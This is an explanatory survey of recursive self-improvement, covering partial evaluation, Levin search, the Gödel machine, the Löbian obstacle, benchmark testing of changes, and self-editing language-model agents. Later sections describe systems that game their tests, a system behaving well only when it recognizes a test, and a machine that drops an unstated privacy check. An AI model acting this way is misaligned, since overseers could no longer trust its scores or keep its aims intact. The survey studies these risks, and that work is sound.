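**First projection.** Specializing the interpreter to DDI, or `spec(int, DDI)`, leaves only the arithmetic:

```
n = n * 2
n = n * 2
n = n + 1
return n
```

This is a compiled version of DDI, although nobody has written a compiler.

**Second projection.** The specializer also takes two inputs, so it can specialize itself. Without this step, it has to work out which parts of the interpreter depend on the letters and which on the number every time it compiles a program. `spec(spec, int)` does this analysis once and produces a compiler for the language, a program that turns any string of letters into the matching arithmetic.

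With many languages, the specializer would repeat some of its work for each new interpreter. The third projection, `spec(spec, spec)`, does that work once and produces a compiler generator, which turns any interpreter into a compiler.

The next step would be to give the generator the specializer itself. Khudobakhshov does not take this step, but the result follows from the equation that defines a specializer. If p, x and y are all the specializer, the equation becomes:

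```
spec(spec, spec)(spec) = spec(spec, spec)
```

The left side is the generator applied to the specializer, and the right side is the generator. The generator has reproduced itself, so another round would change nothing.

Each projection avoids repeated work, but DDI compiles to the same four lines every time. A person would notice that doubling twice is the same as multiplying by four. If the specializer has no rule for combining multiplications, applying it to itself will not add one, however many times this is done.

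A single pass can still be valuable. Khudobakhshov describes supercompilation, a related technique that follows a program's possible states and writes a more efficient program with the same results. Given a simple program that searches a text for a word and rereads letters after a partial match, a supercompiler can produce the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm, which avoids the rereading.

Khudobakhshov also considered a program that corrects a model of the world whenever the model makes a wrong prediction. He could apply this program to itself only by holding the state of the world fixed, and the improved version was useless once the world changed. He concluded that improving such a program in general takes a separate program at a higher level. His argument applies to improvers of this form and doesn't show that every improver needs outside help.

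### How later passes can find more

The compiler stops improving because every pass starts with the same source code, applies the same optimizations and runs them to completion. Changing any of these conditions could let a later pass do better.

#### A search that runs out of time

Suppose the compiler searches for optimizations and has to stop after an hour. A faster copy examines more possibilities in that hour, so it may produce a better program. Yudkowsky noted this exception but expected it to add little.

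How much it adds depends on how much each hour of search finds. In a simple model, the unoptimized compiler has a speed of 1, and the gain from an hour's search is proportional to the speed of the copy that does the searching:

```
next speed = 1 + k × current speed
```

If k is 0.5, the speed rises to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and never passes 2. If k is 1.5, it rises to 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, and grows by more each time. In practice, k would probably fall as the compiler used up the best optimizations. If the number of possible optimizations is finite, a fast enough copy will examine them all within the hour, and the process will reach a fixed point again.

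This solution doesn't require explicit control or compilation knowledge. A compiler could benefit from extra speed even if it could not read its own code.

#### New knowledge from outside

If someone gives the specializer a rule for combining multiplications, DDI compiles to one multiplication and one addition. The rule may also speed up the specializer's own code, just as new rules could speed up CHI, the programming assistant that compiled its own rule compiler. Explicit compilation knowledge makes such improvements much easier, because a person can add one rule and the system can apply it everywhere, including to itself. But the system then improves only as fast as it receives new rules.

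#### Learning from use

A compiler can also use records of how programs run. If the records show that one section of a program takes most of the running time, the compiler can concentrate on optimizing that section. Recompiling with these records can produce different code from the same source code.

Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, describes a system that searches for programs to solve a series of problems, including programs that adapt and reuse what it learned from earlier problems. A neural network can learn from use without representing control knowledge explicitly. But explicit control knowledge lets a system store a lesson as a general rule, such as which optimization to try first on programs with nested loops, and revise the rule later.

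#### Changing the search method

The system could also change how it looks for optimizations, and explicit control knowledge helps most here. If the compiler's search strategy were written as axioms like Genesereth's, the system could try different strategies and keep one that found better optimizations in an hour. The next search would then differ in method as well as speed.

Revising a method isn't always better than keeping a good fixed one. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, tested programs that identify a hidden rule by asking a teacher yes-or-no questions. In one set of tests, every program needed exactly 12 questions, but asking them in a good order let a program answer more inputs with certainty before it had finished. Halfway through, Lu changed which inputs were most common. After that, a program with a fixed order could answer about 9 percent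 of inputs with certainty, averaged over the questions, while one that revised its method could answer 50 percent. But a simple fixed method that chose each question by looking at a current sample of inputs reached 53 percent in about a ninth of the computing time. Lu notes that the experiment gives no evidence that the improver itself improved.

### How much a better search can gain

A better search method may gain little in the long run, because simple fixed programs can come within a constant factor of the best possible speed. The computer scientist Leonid Levin found such a method for problems whose answers are easy to check. Hutter (2002) explains a simple variant in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*.

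The method lists all possible programs and runs them in turns. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second step of those that remain, and so on:

```
1 2 1 3 1 2 1 4 1 2 1 3 1 2 1 5 ...
```

The method checks each answer a program gives and stops when one is correct. Program 20 gets about one step in a million, so if it is the fastest way to solve the problem, the search takes about a million times as long as running program 20 alone. That is very slow, but the factor stays the same however large the problem becomes.

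Because the list contains every program, it also contains every better search method. Hutter uses this fact to compare the simple method with one that divides the time more carefully. The simple method spends a fixed share of its steps running the more careful one, so it is at most a constant factor slower. The same would be true of any search method that a self-improving system later discovered for these problems.

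Hutter's own algorithm also works on problems whose answers are hard to check. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), its main idea is to search through all proofs instead of all programs. It starts with a known way to solve the problem and does three things at once:

1. It spends 10 percent of its time going through every possible proof. It looks for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers as the known one, within a stated time limit.
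2. It spends another 10 percent calculating what those time limits are for the problem at hand.
3. It spends the remaining 80 percent running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. If the program doesn't finish, the algorithm tries again with twice as many steps.

For any program p that has such a proof, Hutter showed that:

```
total time ≤ 5 × (time limit for p) + d × (time to calculate that limit) + c
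```

The numbers d and c depend on p but not on the size of the problem. For example, the usual way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about 2n³ steps. Hutter didn't know whether any method takes about n² log n steps. If one does, and has a suitable proof, his algorithm is at most about five times slower than that method on large enough tables, even if nobody ever discovers it.

The difficulty is how large "large enough" has to be. Hutter's bound on c roughly doubles with every binary digit in the proof. For a proof of 1,000 binary digits, about as much text as one long sentence, the bound on the number of steps has more than 300 digits. Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous," and Yampolskiy considers Levin's brute-force approach infeasible for self-improvement.

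For the problems these results cover, no sequence of rewrites can keep producing methods with the required proofs whose advantage over Hutter's algorithm grows without limit as problems get larger. But the results have almost no bearing on practical progress. A system that cut the time for a task from longer than the age of the universe to one second might have improved only a constant.

### Problems with no fastest program

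Hutter describes a theorem by Manuel Blum, which shows that certain problems have an unending series of programs, each faster than the last. This doesn't contradict Hutter's result, because his algorithm considers only programs with proofs that they are correct and fast enough, and some programs in Blum's series have no such proof.

Blum's theorem shows that self-improvement need not end at a perfect program, because some problems have no fastest program. But a system can't use the theorem to keep improving, because no program can generate the series of ever-faster programs. The programs in the series also get longer, so a machine with limited memory could hold only some of them. Russell's bounded optimality therefore still sets a limit for any real machine. The theorem also doesn't show that any task people care about lacks a fastest program.

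### Improvement in a closed system

The limits on search leave open whether a system could improve a great deal without any new information. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) argues that it could. He considers a closed system that receives nothing from outside, and an observer who judges its performance but can't give it feedback. In his view, the system can master any ability if it meets three conditions:

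- Feedback: something inside the system has to tell it which results are better, and this signal has to keep agreeing with the observer's judgement.
- Coverage: the system has to keep producing experience that is varied enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- Scale: the system needs enough memory and computing power.

Schaul's example is a system that writes mathematical proofs. It contains a proof checker and a collection of unproved statements, and rewards itself for each new proof. It can also propose smaller results and save them for later. Over time, it might learn to propose more useful ones and eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when Schaul wrote. The information needed for the proof could all follow from the axioms the system started with, but the system would still have to find the proof.

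The self-compiling compiler has good feedback if it can time its own copies, but it has almost no coverage, since each pass produces the same program as the last. Its list of optimizations is also fixed. Schaul argues that a system's fixed parts limit its eventual performance, and that making them changeable can only raise that limit, because the system could always change them back. He adds that the learning process itself might get in the way, so the limit may rise without the system getting any closer to it.

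Outside mathematics, feedback is harder to provide. Schaul wrote in 2024 that no existing method of training language models gave feedback good enough for open-ended improvement in a closed system. Predicting the next word was too different from what users wanted, people's judgements came from outside the system, and a model trained to imitate those judgements could be exploited. He proposed using many narrow "language games," such as debates and negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. An agent could eventually write its own games, but it would need a reliable way to decide which ones were worth playing.

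In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that improvement against a fixed outside standard works well but eventually levels off. They also cite a theoretical argument that language models trained on their own output can't improve without limit unless they have a lasting supply of outside information or a different kind of architecture. They note that nobody has established how much outside information is enough.

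The disagreement is partly about what counts as outside the system. Schaul includes the proof checker in his closed system, but a checker written by people can correct a model's mistakes much as an outside source can. A language model that judged its own proofs without a checker would be much less able to correct its mistakes.

### What no amount of revision can compute

Lu's theory sets a different kind of limit, on which questions a self-improving system can answer even with unlimited time. Lu defines a level of computability as all the yes-or-no questions that programs could settle with a given set of resources, such as a database or a teacher. A question belongs to the level even if a program would need a billion years to settle it.

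Suppose a system repeatedly rewrites itself, including the part that does the rewriting. It may make any number of changes, provided that a computer can carry out each one and that the system always stops and gives a correct answer. Lu shows that the system can't leave its original level, because a single unchanging program could start with the system's original code, simulate every rewrite in order, and give the same final answer.

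No ordinary program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. This is the halting problem, the best-known example of a problem ordinary programs can't solve, and a system can't become able to solve it by revising itself. This limit on what the system can do is separate from the limits on certifying improvements that *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) examines.

In practice, a system can still improve enormously within this limit. Lu gives the example of a system that can answer every question of some kind, but slowly. It works out the answers one at a time and stores them, so the range of questions it can answer quickly grows forever, even though the system never leaves its original level.

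Outside resources can change the level even if the program stays the same. A program that only forwards questions to a more powerful source can answer whatever that source can. But a fixed, finite list of the source's answers doesn't change the level, because an ordinary program could contain the same list.

The requirement that the system stop also matters. Suppose a system starts by answering that a program will never finish, runs the program, and changes its answer if the program finishes. The system's answer is eventually correct for every program and changes at most once. But while the program is running, the system can't tell whether its answer is final.

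## How a system can tell that a change to itself is an improvement

A self-improving system has to decide whether to keep each change before seeing all its consequences. The judgement premise requires it to make these decisions well enough that improvements outweigh damage. The system can try to prove that a change is good or test it on examples. The Gödel machine is the best-known design that relies on proof.

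### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot. The other searches for a proof that rewriting the machine's software in some way would be worthwhile. The rewrite can change any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The proofs start from axioms that the machine stores as part of its own code. Besides the usual axioms of arithmetic, logic and probability, they describe:

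- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the computer's memory
- the machine's initial software, which can include its own description for the reason Kleene's recursion theorem gives
- the environment, as far as the builders understand it, which may mean only a range of possible probabilities
- the utility function, a formula for how much success the machine can expect in the rest of its life, after subtracting costs such as the time it spends looking for proofs.

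The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs that try to write proofs. As in Levin's method, every program gets a share of the time, and simpler ones get more.
2. These programs can add to a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as "add this axiom" or "apply this rule of inference," so an invalid step can't get in. One instruction reads part of the machine's memory and records the contents as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn what it does.
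3. A program can also propose new code for the machine.
4. When a program asks for a check, the machine looks at whether the latest line of the proof is a "target theorem" about the new code:

```
utility if the machine switches to the new code at time t
    > utility if it keeps running the old code at time t
```

5. If it is, and there is still time, the machine waits until t and hands control to the new code.

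The second line of the target theorem includes everything the old code would later do, such as finding better rewrites. Suppose a rewrite would earn the machine 110 points but end its search, while a little more searching would find a rewrite worth 120. Keeping the old code is then worth about 120 points, so the target theorem is false for the 110-point rewrite. If the axioms are true, the machine can't prove the theorem and will keep searching.

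Schmidhuber therefore calls any rewrite the machine accepts "globally optimal," meaning that switching now is better than waiting for whatever the present searcher might find later. The comparison also counts the rewrite's effects on all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a separate proof that it is getting better at improving itself. But the rewrite is optimal only relative to the axioms, utility function and searcher the machine already has, and the machine can't adopt even a very good rewrite unless it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile.

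Small rewrites are often easier to justify than large ones. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. An agent can prove that it should leave for the shops now without working out the best route. He also suggests that a machine may easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher is worthwhile, since it only has to show which option is better, not calculate the value of either.

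### Why nobody has built a full version

One difficulty is that the search for a proof can be extremely slow, for the same reason that Levin's method is. Schmidhuber left open which ready-made theorems builders should supply so that the machine would not have to prove everything from scratch. AI systems have become far better at proving theorems since 2003, so this difficulty is less serious now.

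The axioms are a harder problem, because to prove that a new way of diagnosing patients is better, the machine would need a formal description of patients, diseases and hospitals accurate enough to settle the question. Schmidhuber points out that axioms can describe uncertainty, and that researchers already prove theorems about methods for uncertain environments. But those theorems depend on assumptions about the environment that someone has to know are true. If they are false, a valid proof can justify a harmful rewrite. Real hardware also makes errors, so Schmidhuber thinks the most realistic version would prove only that statements are true with a certain probability.

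### No procedure can judge every change

Even with better axioms, the machine could not judge every change perfectly. *The Self-Improvement Problem* considers any automatic "gate" that examines a current program and a proposed replacement, and always answers "accept" or "reject." The paper proves that no such gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else, even for a very simple measure of quality, in which a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 and 0 otherwise.

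Suppose the current program scores 0. The replacement can defeat the gate in the same way that a program can defeat any test that tries to predict its answer:

```
if the gate accepts this program: output 0
if the gate rejects this program: output 1
```

If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement is no better than the old program, and if the gate rejects it, the replacement is an improvement. The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behavior, as long as some program can score higher than another.

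Several ways around this also fail. The gate can fail even at the easier job of returning one improvement from a list of proposals that contains at least one, because the list can include a program that does the opposite of what the gate predicts. A gate that flips coins, so that no program can predict its answer, and is wrong no more than a third of the time is also impossible. An ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer, which would make it a perfect gate. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the proposals it gets wrong harder to find, but they still exist, and each decision to accept or reject reveals a little about how the gate works.

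All of this concerns the worst case, and recursive self-improvement doesn't need a perfect gate. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. A gate that demands a proof, like the Gödel machine's, is far more useful, and it is also safe if its axioms are true. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that such a gate will miss infinitely many real improvements, but the system could still find enough to improve a great deal.

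Time limits also help, because a gate that judges a fixed number of proposals by what each does in a fixed number of steps can run them all. The contrary program no longer works, since it would have to run the whole gate within its own time limit, and the gate takes longer than that. But the gate now guarantees only that the replacement scores better within the time limit.

### Löb's theorem and the two agents

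A system that relies on proof has another problem when its successor will also rely on proof. Imagine two agents, A and B, that act only after proving from a shared set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. B reasons in the same way as A but faster, and A is considering whether to let B replace it. A would like to argue:

1. B will act only if it has proved from T that the action is safe.
2. Anything that T proves is true.
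3. Therefore, anything B does will be safe.

A can confirm the first step by reading B's code. The second step seems just as harmless, because A already relies on T for its own decisions. But A has to prove it from T, and in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed what would follow. For any sentence S:

```
if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true",
then T proves S
```

If T proved the second step for every sentence, it would therefore prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. A consistent T can't prove the second step for every sentence, so A can't use this argument to approve B. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

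If A knew exactly what B would do, it could avoid the obstacle by looking for its own proof that each action was safe. But the reason to build B is that it will think of things A hasn't. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) draws the same distinction between approving one particular judgement and the harder task of affirming in advance that every judgement a second agent might make will be correct.

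People often approve future reasoning without predicting it. The LessWrong page *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player who decides to think for another minute. The player can't know what those thoughts will be, but expects them to be aimed at winning. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about a future or more capable agent. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of predicting minds smarter than one's own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) presents it as one part of making sure that an intelligence explosion turns out well for people.

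Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied the obstacle in a design much like the Gödel machine. Their agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted "suggester" that can propose an alternative if it proves that the alternative is at least as good. The agent could not justify even some obviously safe rewrites. They also warn that if the default is to keep using the same procedure, as in a Gödel machine, the suggester will have great difficulty proving anything useful. This casts some doubt on Schmidhuber's example of the faster proof searcher. A faster searcher is valuable mainly because it finds more rewrites, and the machine can show that those rewrites will be good only by showing that its future proofs can be trusted.

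Adding the second step to T as an axiom makes T inconsistent, and Fallenstein and Soares give an example of the bad decisions that can follow. An agent wants someone to press a button eventually but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its future self will either press it or have proved that the button will still get pressed later. Either way, the button gets pressed, so waiting does no harm. The agent reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that can't trust its future self in this way has to press the button now, so the Löbian obstacle sometimes prevents a mistake.

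### What work on Vingean reflection has achieved

One partial solution uses a series of theories. T0 is a standard set of axioms, T1 adds the assumption that everything T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, but T6 is a weaker theory. After seven rewrites, the agent reaches T0 and can't justify another in this way. Starting at T1000 would allow a thousand rewrites before the agent reached the same limit.

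A better solution reverses the direction. Fallenstein and Soares cite a proof that there is an endless series of theories in which each theory proves only true statements and supports trust in the next. An agent could then approve any number of rewrites. The trust covers only statements that a computer could check one case at a time, such as "for every n, the AI does not destroy the world in the first n steps." They explain how to fit a goal of maximizing total reward into this form, if a computer can calculate the rewards and later rewards count for less.

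This result shows that Löb's theorem does not rule out an unlimited series of proved rewrites, although the agent still needs a formal description of its environment. Progress toward more realistic agents has been slower. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that the results up to then applied only to limited ways of making decisions, such as accepting any option that is good enough. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) found that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposed two that don't.

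Another approach is to replace proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But according to Fallenstein and Soares, a system that used probabilities to avoid the obstacle ran into almost the same procrastination paradox.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that certain agents that maximize expected utility would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The proofs assume that the world rewards agents for what they do and not for how they think, since otherwise someone could pay an agent to change. One proof also assumes that an agent's separate decisions never work against each other. For example, an agent might get $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red one twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects to press red the other time, it will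 press red this time too, and would have been better off modifying itself to press green. Demski and colleagues call the assumption that such traps don't arise "bold and unjustifiable," and try to replace it with weaker ones.

These difficulties haven't stopped existing AI systems from improving, because those systems don't prove anything about their successors. The difficulties matter to anyone who wants to be almost certain that a system will remain safe through a long series of rewrites.

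### Provers that extend themselves safely

Some theorem provers have accepted new reasoning procedures without running into the Löbian obstacle. In 1981, Robert Boyer and J Moore described a way to add "metafunctions" to their theorem prover. Suppose the prover has to simplify a + b + c = b + d. Using only basic rules of algebra, it would need several steps to rearrange the terms and remove b from both sides. A user can instead write a function that removes all the shared terms at once. The prover must first prove that the function's output always has the same meaning as its input. It can then run the function instead of taking the separate steps.

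Jared Davis went further with Milawa, a prover he described in his 2009 doctoral thesis. Milawa starts with a proof checker that accepts only very small steps and is simple enough for people to inspect. This checker verifies a proof about a second, more powerful checker:

```
if the new checker accepts a formula,
then the original rules can prove that formula
```

Milawa then switches to the new checker, which accepts larger steps, making it practical to verify the next checker. The last of its eleven levels can use advanced methods that would take an enormous number of steps at the first level. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used a separate prover to verify that Milawa proves only true theorems, down to the machine code that runs it.

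Löb's theorem is no obstacle here because Milawa proves only that the new checker accepts nothing the original rules couldn't prove. It never has to prove that the original rules lead only to truths, so people or another prover have to supply the confidence in those rules. Milawa can therefore change how it checks proofs any number of times without changing what counts as proved.

This is a form of compilation, since the new checker gives the same answers with less work, and it has the same limits. Milawa still can't prove anything that its original rules don't imply. The proof guarantees that the new checker is correct but not that it is faster, which can be checked by timing it. Davis came up with the new checkers himself.

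Even so, a similar arrangement could make many changes to control knowledge safe. If a small, fixed checker inspects every finished proof, the rest of the inference engine can change its search methods freely without making the system accept a false conclusion. Most decisions outside mathematics have no such checker.

### Testing instead of proving

Zhang and colleagues found that practical self-improving systems, including several named after the Gödel machine, use statistical estimates and benchmark scores instead of proofs. Schmidhuber took a similar approach in the 1990s, before designing the Gödel machine. His "success-story algorithm" let a program change itself and periodically undid changes that had not been followed by faster rewards. It judged each change partly by the later changes it led to, which is what matters for recursive self-improvement. But rewards can also come faster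 by luck or because the tasks got easier.

Small improvements are hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose an agent can solve 50 percent of tasks of a certain kind, and a change would raise this to 52 percent. In a test of 100 tasks, chance typically moves the score by about 5 points in either direction, more than the 2 points gained from the change. The agent would need to try about 5,000 tasks with each version to reduce the typical error in the measured difference between them to 1 point.

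An agent that picks the best of many changes is more likely to mistake luck for improvement. Suppose an agent that solves 50 percent of tasks tries 20 changes that have no effect, and tests each on a different set of 100 tasks. The highest score will be about 59 percent on average, so the best change will look like a 9-point improvement. A second test on new tasks would usually reveal the mistake.

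Testing every change on the same tasks makes the comparison fairer, but leads to overfitting, in which the system adapts to those tasks. For example, if most of the programming problems in a benchmark involve sorting lists, the system may keep changes that help with sorting but make it worse at other problems. New tasks help, but people or another system have to keep supplying them.

It takes even more work to find out whether the agent has become better at improving itself. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, point out that a system can keep producing better agents while its method of improving them stays the same. To compare two methods, someone has to use each one to make a series of changes and test the results. If a series has 50 changes and each takes 100 tasks to test, trying both methods once takes 10,000 tasks, and the difference between them could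 still be due to luck.

A test can also be accurate and still mislead, if it leaves something out. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves this with programs that have a time limit on each task. With ten tasks and a limit of one minute, the example works like this. The original program solves every task but always takes two minutes, so its score is 0. Each rewrite makes the program fast at one task and unable to do another:

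| Rewrites | Solved in time (the score) | Solved, but too late | Not solved | Tasks it can really solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The score rises with every rewrite while the number of tasks the program can solve falls by half. Neither luck nor an attempt to fool the test explains the rising score. The paper recommends occasionally repeating the test with a much longer time limit, which would show the loss after the first rewrite, but this works only if the designers have guessed what the usual test leaves out.

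Some systems exploit their tests. Eurisko's heuristic H59, for example, added its name to other heuristics' discoveries. A program that writes code could learn to recognize the test cases and print the expected answers. If a language model judges the results, the system could learn what kind of writing the model scores highly. Any process that keeps whatever scores highest will tend to find such tricks, with or without any intent to cheat.

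Asking a model to judge its own work is not yet a good substitute for testing. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which language models often failed to correct mistakes even when told where the mistakes were, and in which mistaken reflection reinforced false beliefs. Liu and colleagues report that revision works better when the system can identify errors reliably, for example by running a program and reading the error messages. Testing is therefore most trustworthy for work like programming and mathematics, where much of the feedback doesn't depend on opinion.

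### Whether the aims survive

A change can make a system more capable and also alter its aims. The Gödel machine has the strongest protection against this, because its aims are part of its axioms. One objection is that it could replace its utility function with one that gives huge rewards for nothing. Schmidhuber replies that the machine could change its utility function only if the change were beneficial according to the present one, and this change would not be.

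Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would give up some of its abilities if that served its goals. He notes that if the greatest reward came from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine might delete its own proof searcher. But it would protect a badly written utility function as carefully as a good one. If the builders forgot to include the privacy of clients' records, the machine could correctly prove that skipping a privacy check was an improvement, because it judges improvements only by that function.

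Milawa's method would detect any change that let the prover accept something the original rules couldn't prove. A system could use the same method to preserve a rule about its behavior, if someone could state the rule exactly and prove that the new version obeyed it. The method would not detect other changes, such as changes in which theorems the system tries to prove or what it uses them for.

Demski and colleagues study whether an agent would want to change its own aims or safeguards. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. A single property, such as avoiding harm to people, is unlikely to tile unless the rest of the agent's design supports it. Their results concern only motives, so an agent that wanted to keep its aims could still damage them by accident, as someone might while editing code they didn't fully understand.

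Ordinary tests of ability would usually miss a change in a system's aims, because a system can pursue many different aims and still do well on the same tasks. Tests of the aims themselves are better, but they can miss rare cases. If a rewrite makes a system break a rule in one of every 10,000 situations, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen situations has only about a 10 percent chance of catching it. A system that can recognize the test might also behave well only during the test.

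Current language-model agents have to rely on tests like these. Developers can prevent an agent from editing its written instructions and can check that they haven't changed. But the agent's aims also depend on its model's weights, which contain no utility function that a proof could refer to. To prove that a rewrite preserved those aims, someone would first have to find out what they were and write them down exactly.

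## Language-model agents that rewrite their own code

Since 2023, researchers have built language-model agents that edit their own scaffolds. Most of these systems repeat the same loop:

1. Choose an existing version of the agent and look at where it failed.
2. Use a language model to propose a change to the agent's code, and make the change.
3. Run the new version on a set of tasks.
4. Score the results.
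5. Keep the new version or discard it.

Lenat's program Eurisko ran a similar loop in the 1980s, but it broke long pieces of code almost every time it edited them. Language models can rewrite a whole file and often leave it working, so they supply much of the competence Eurisko lacked. Their weights usually stay fixed during the loop, so any gains come from using the same model better. The systems differ mainly in how much of the loop they can change.

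### Programs that improve the improver

STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, starts with a program that uses a language model to improve other programs. It applies this improver to the improver's own source code and scores each new version by the quality of the programs it produces. The language model itself stays fixed. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai et al., 2026) reports that with GPT-4, the improver got better over a few rounds and the final version also worked on new kinds of tasks. With weaker models, the improver got worse. These models had the same access to its code, so they failed because they weren't competent enough to improve it.

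Gödel Agent is a single program that solves tasks and rewrites itself while it runs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that Gödel Agent rewrites itself by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program in memory without restarting it. The agent can replace even the code that makes the replacements, so it can change almost everything except the model.

In a third system, SICA (the Self-Improving Coding Agent), the best version so far always edits its own code. Over 15 rounds, SICA's best score on 50 programming tasks rose from 17 to 53 percent. But its developers used the same tasks to choose the best version and to report its score, so some of the gain may be luck or overfitting.

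### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at editing itself. Getting better at writing poems, for example, would not help it edit its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, reduced this problem by choosing programming tasks. Their agent is written in Python, so they expected that as it got better at the tasks, it would also get better at editing itself.

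The first version was a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. In each round, an existing version reads the records of its own failures, receives a proposal for one new feature, and adds it to its code. The system keeps every version that can still edit code, even those with low scores. The agent can't change the language model, the tests, the rule for choosing which version to edit next, or the procedure for turning failures into proposals. Unlike the original Gödel machine, the system tests changes instead of proving that they help.

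Over 80 rounds, the agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems in existing Python projects. In a separate run, its score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agent had learned to edit individual lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

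These improvements also helped a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19 percent of 200 tasks, about the same as with the older model used in the run, while the evolved scaffold solved 59.5 percent.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the system without self-modification by having the original agent make every edit. The agents it produced improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. In another test, they kept only the latest working version, and one bad edit then made later improvements harder. Keeping older versions let the full system recover from such edits and even build on some of them. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than the versions they were built from.

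The full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each comparison run cost about $10,000. All the runs had the same number of rounds, but the self-improving system cost more than twice as much, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of self-modification. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives a cost of about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot for a similar run with newer models. Most of this money goes to testing the agents rather than editing them.

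### Choosing parents and changing the judge

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead chooses which version to edit next using the combined score of each version's existing descendants. Its developers found that this score was more strongly correlated with how good an agent's descendants would be (0.63 to 0.78) than the agent's own score was (0.27 to 0.44).

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks, but its two modified versions solve 20 each. Agent B solves 24, and its two modified versions solve 33 each. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule would tend to favor A because A's own score is higher. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor B, whose family has solved 50 percent of its tasks, compared with 39 percent for A's.

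With equal budgets of 800 evaluations, the best Huxley agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 for SICA. Each system had only one run, so luck could easily explain these differences. Such small samples are common because testing is expensive. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also used 60 tasks, chosen by ChatGPT, from each of two newer benchmarks. The correlations matter more than the Huxley machine's score because they cast doubt on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving its own code.

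The systems so far use a fixed scoring method. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets some of the judges improve along with the agents they score. In each stage of the search, one judge scores every agent, while possible replacements are tested separately against answers from people or other reliable sources. A replacement takes over only if it does better on that test. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old judge, because they are not comparable with the new judge's scores. The system can edit the agents, the judges and the improver, but not the reliable answers or the code that runs the search.

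Letting the system revise its own judge helps most with work that has no automatic test. When the system wrote scientific papers, a separate panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5 percent of them, up from 21.8 percent with a fixed judge. The system's own reviewers had been too lenient toward papers written by AI, and it corrected this by collecting papers that an old reviewer had accepted and rewarding new reviewers for rejecting them.

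The gains were less clear in programming. Iacob and colleagues tested scaffolds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 tasks that the search had not used. With the model set to low reasoning effort, the scaffold from the Red Queen search solved 23 tasks, and one from a search with fixed judges solved 21. Again, each search ran only once, and the Red Queen search used more computing to find its best scaffold.

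| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Red Queen scaffold | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 82.1% | 13.3 |
| Medium | 76.8% | 85.7% | 8.9 |
| High | 83.0% | 85.7% | 2.7 |

The scaffold helped much less when the model reasoned for longer. Much of what the search found may therefore have been a substitute for more reasoning, although the longer reasoning also left less room for improvement.

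### Hyperagents and AIDE²

The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed procedure for turning failures into proposals was designed for programming, and the system made almost no progress on other tasks until people customized it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and an improver, which can rewrite both. The language model, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

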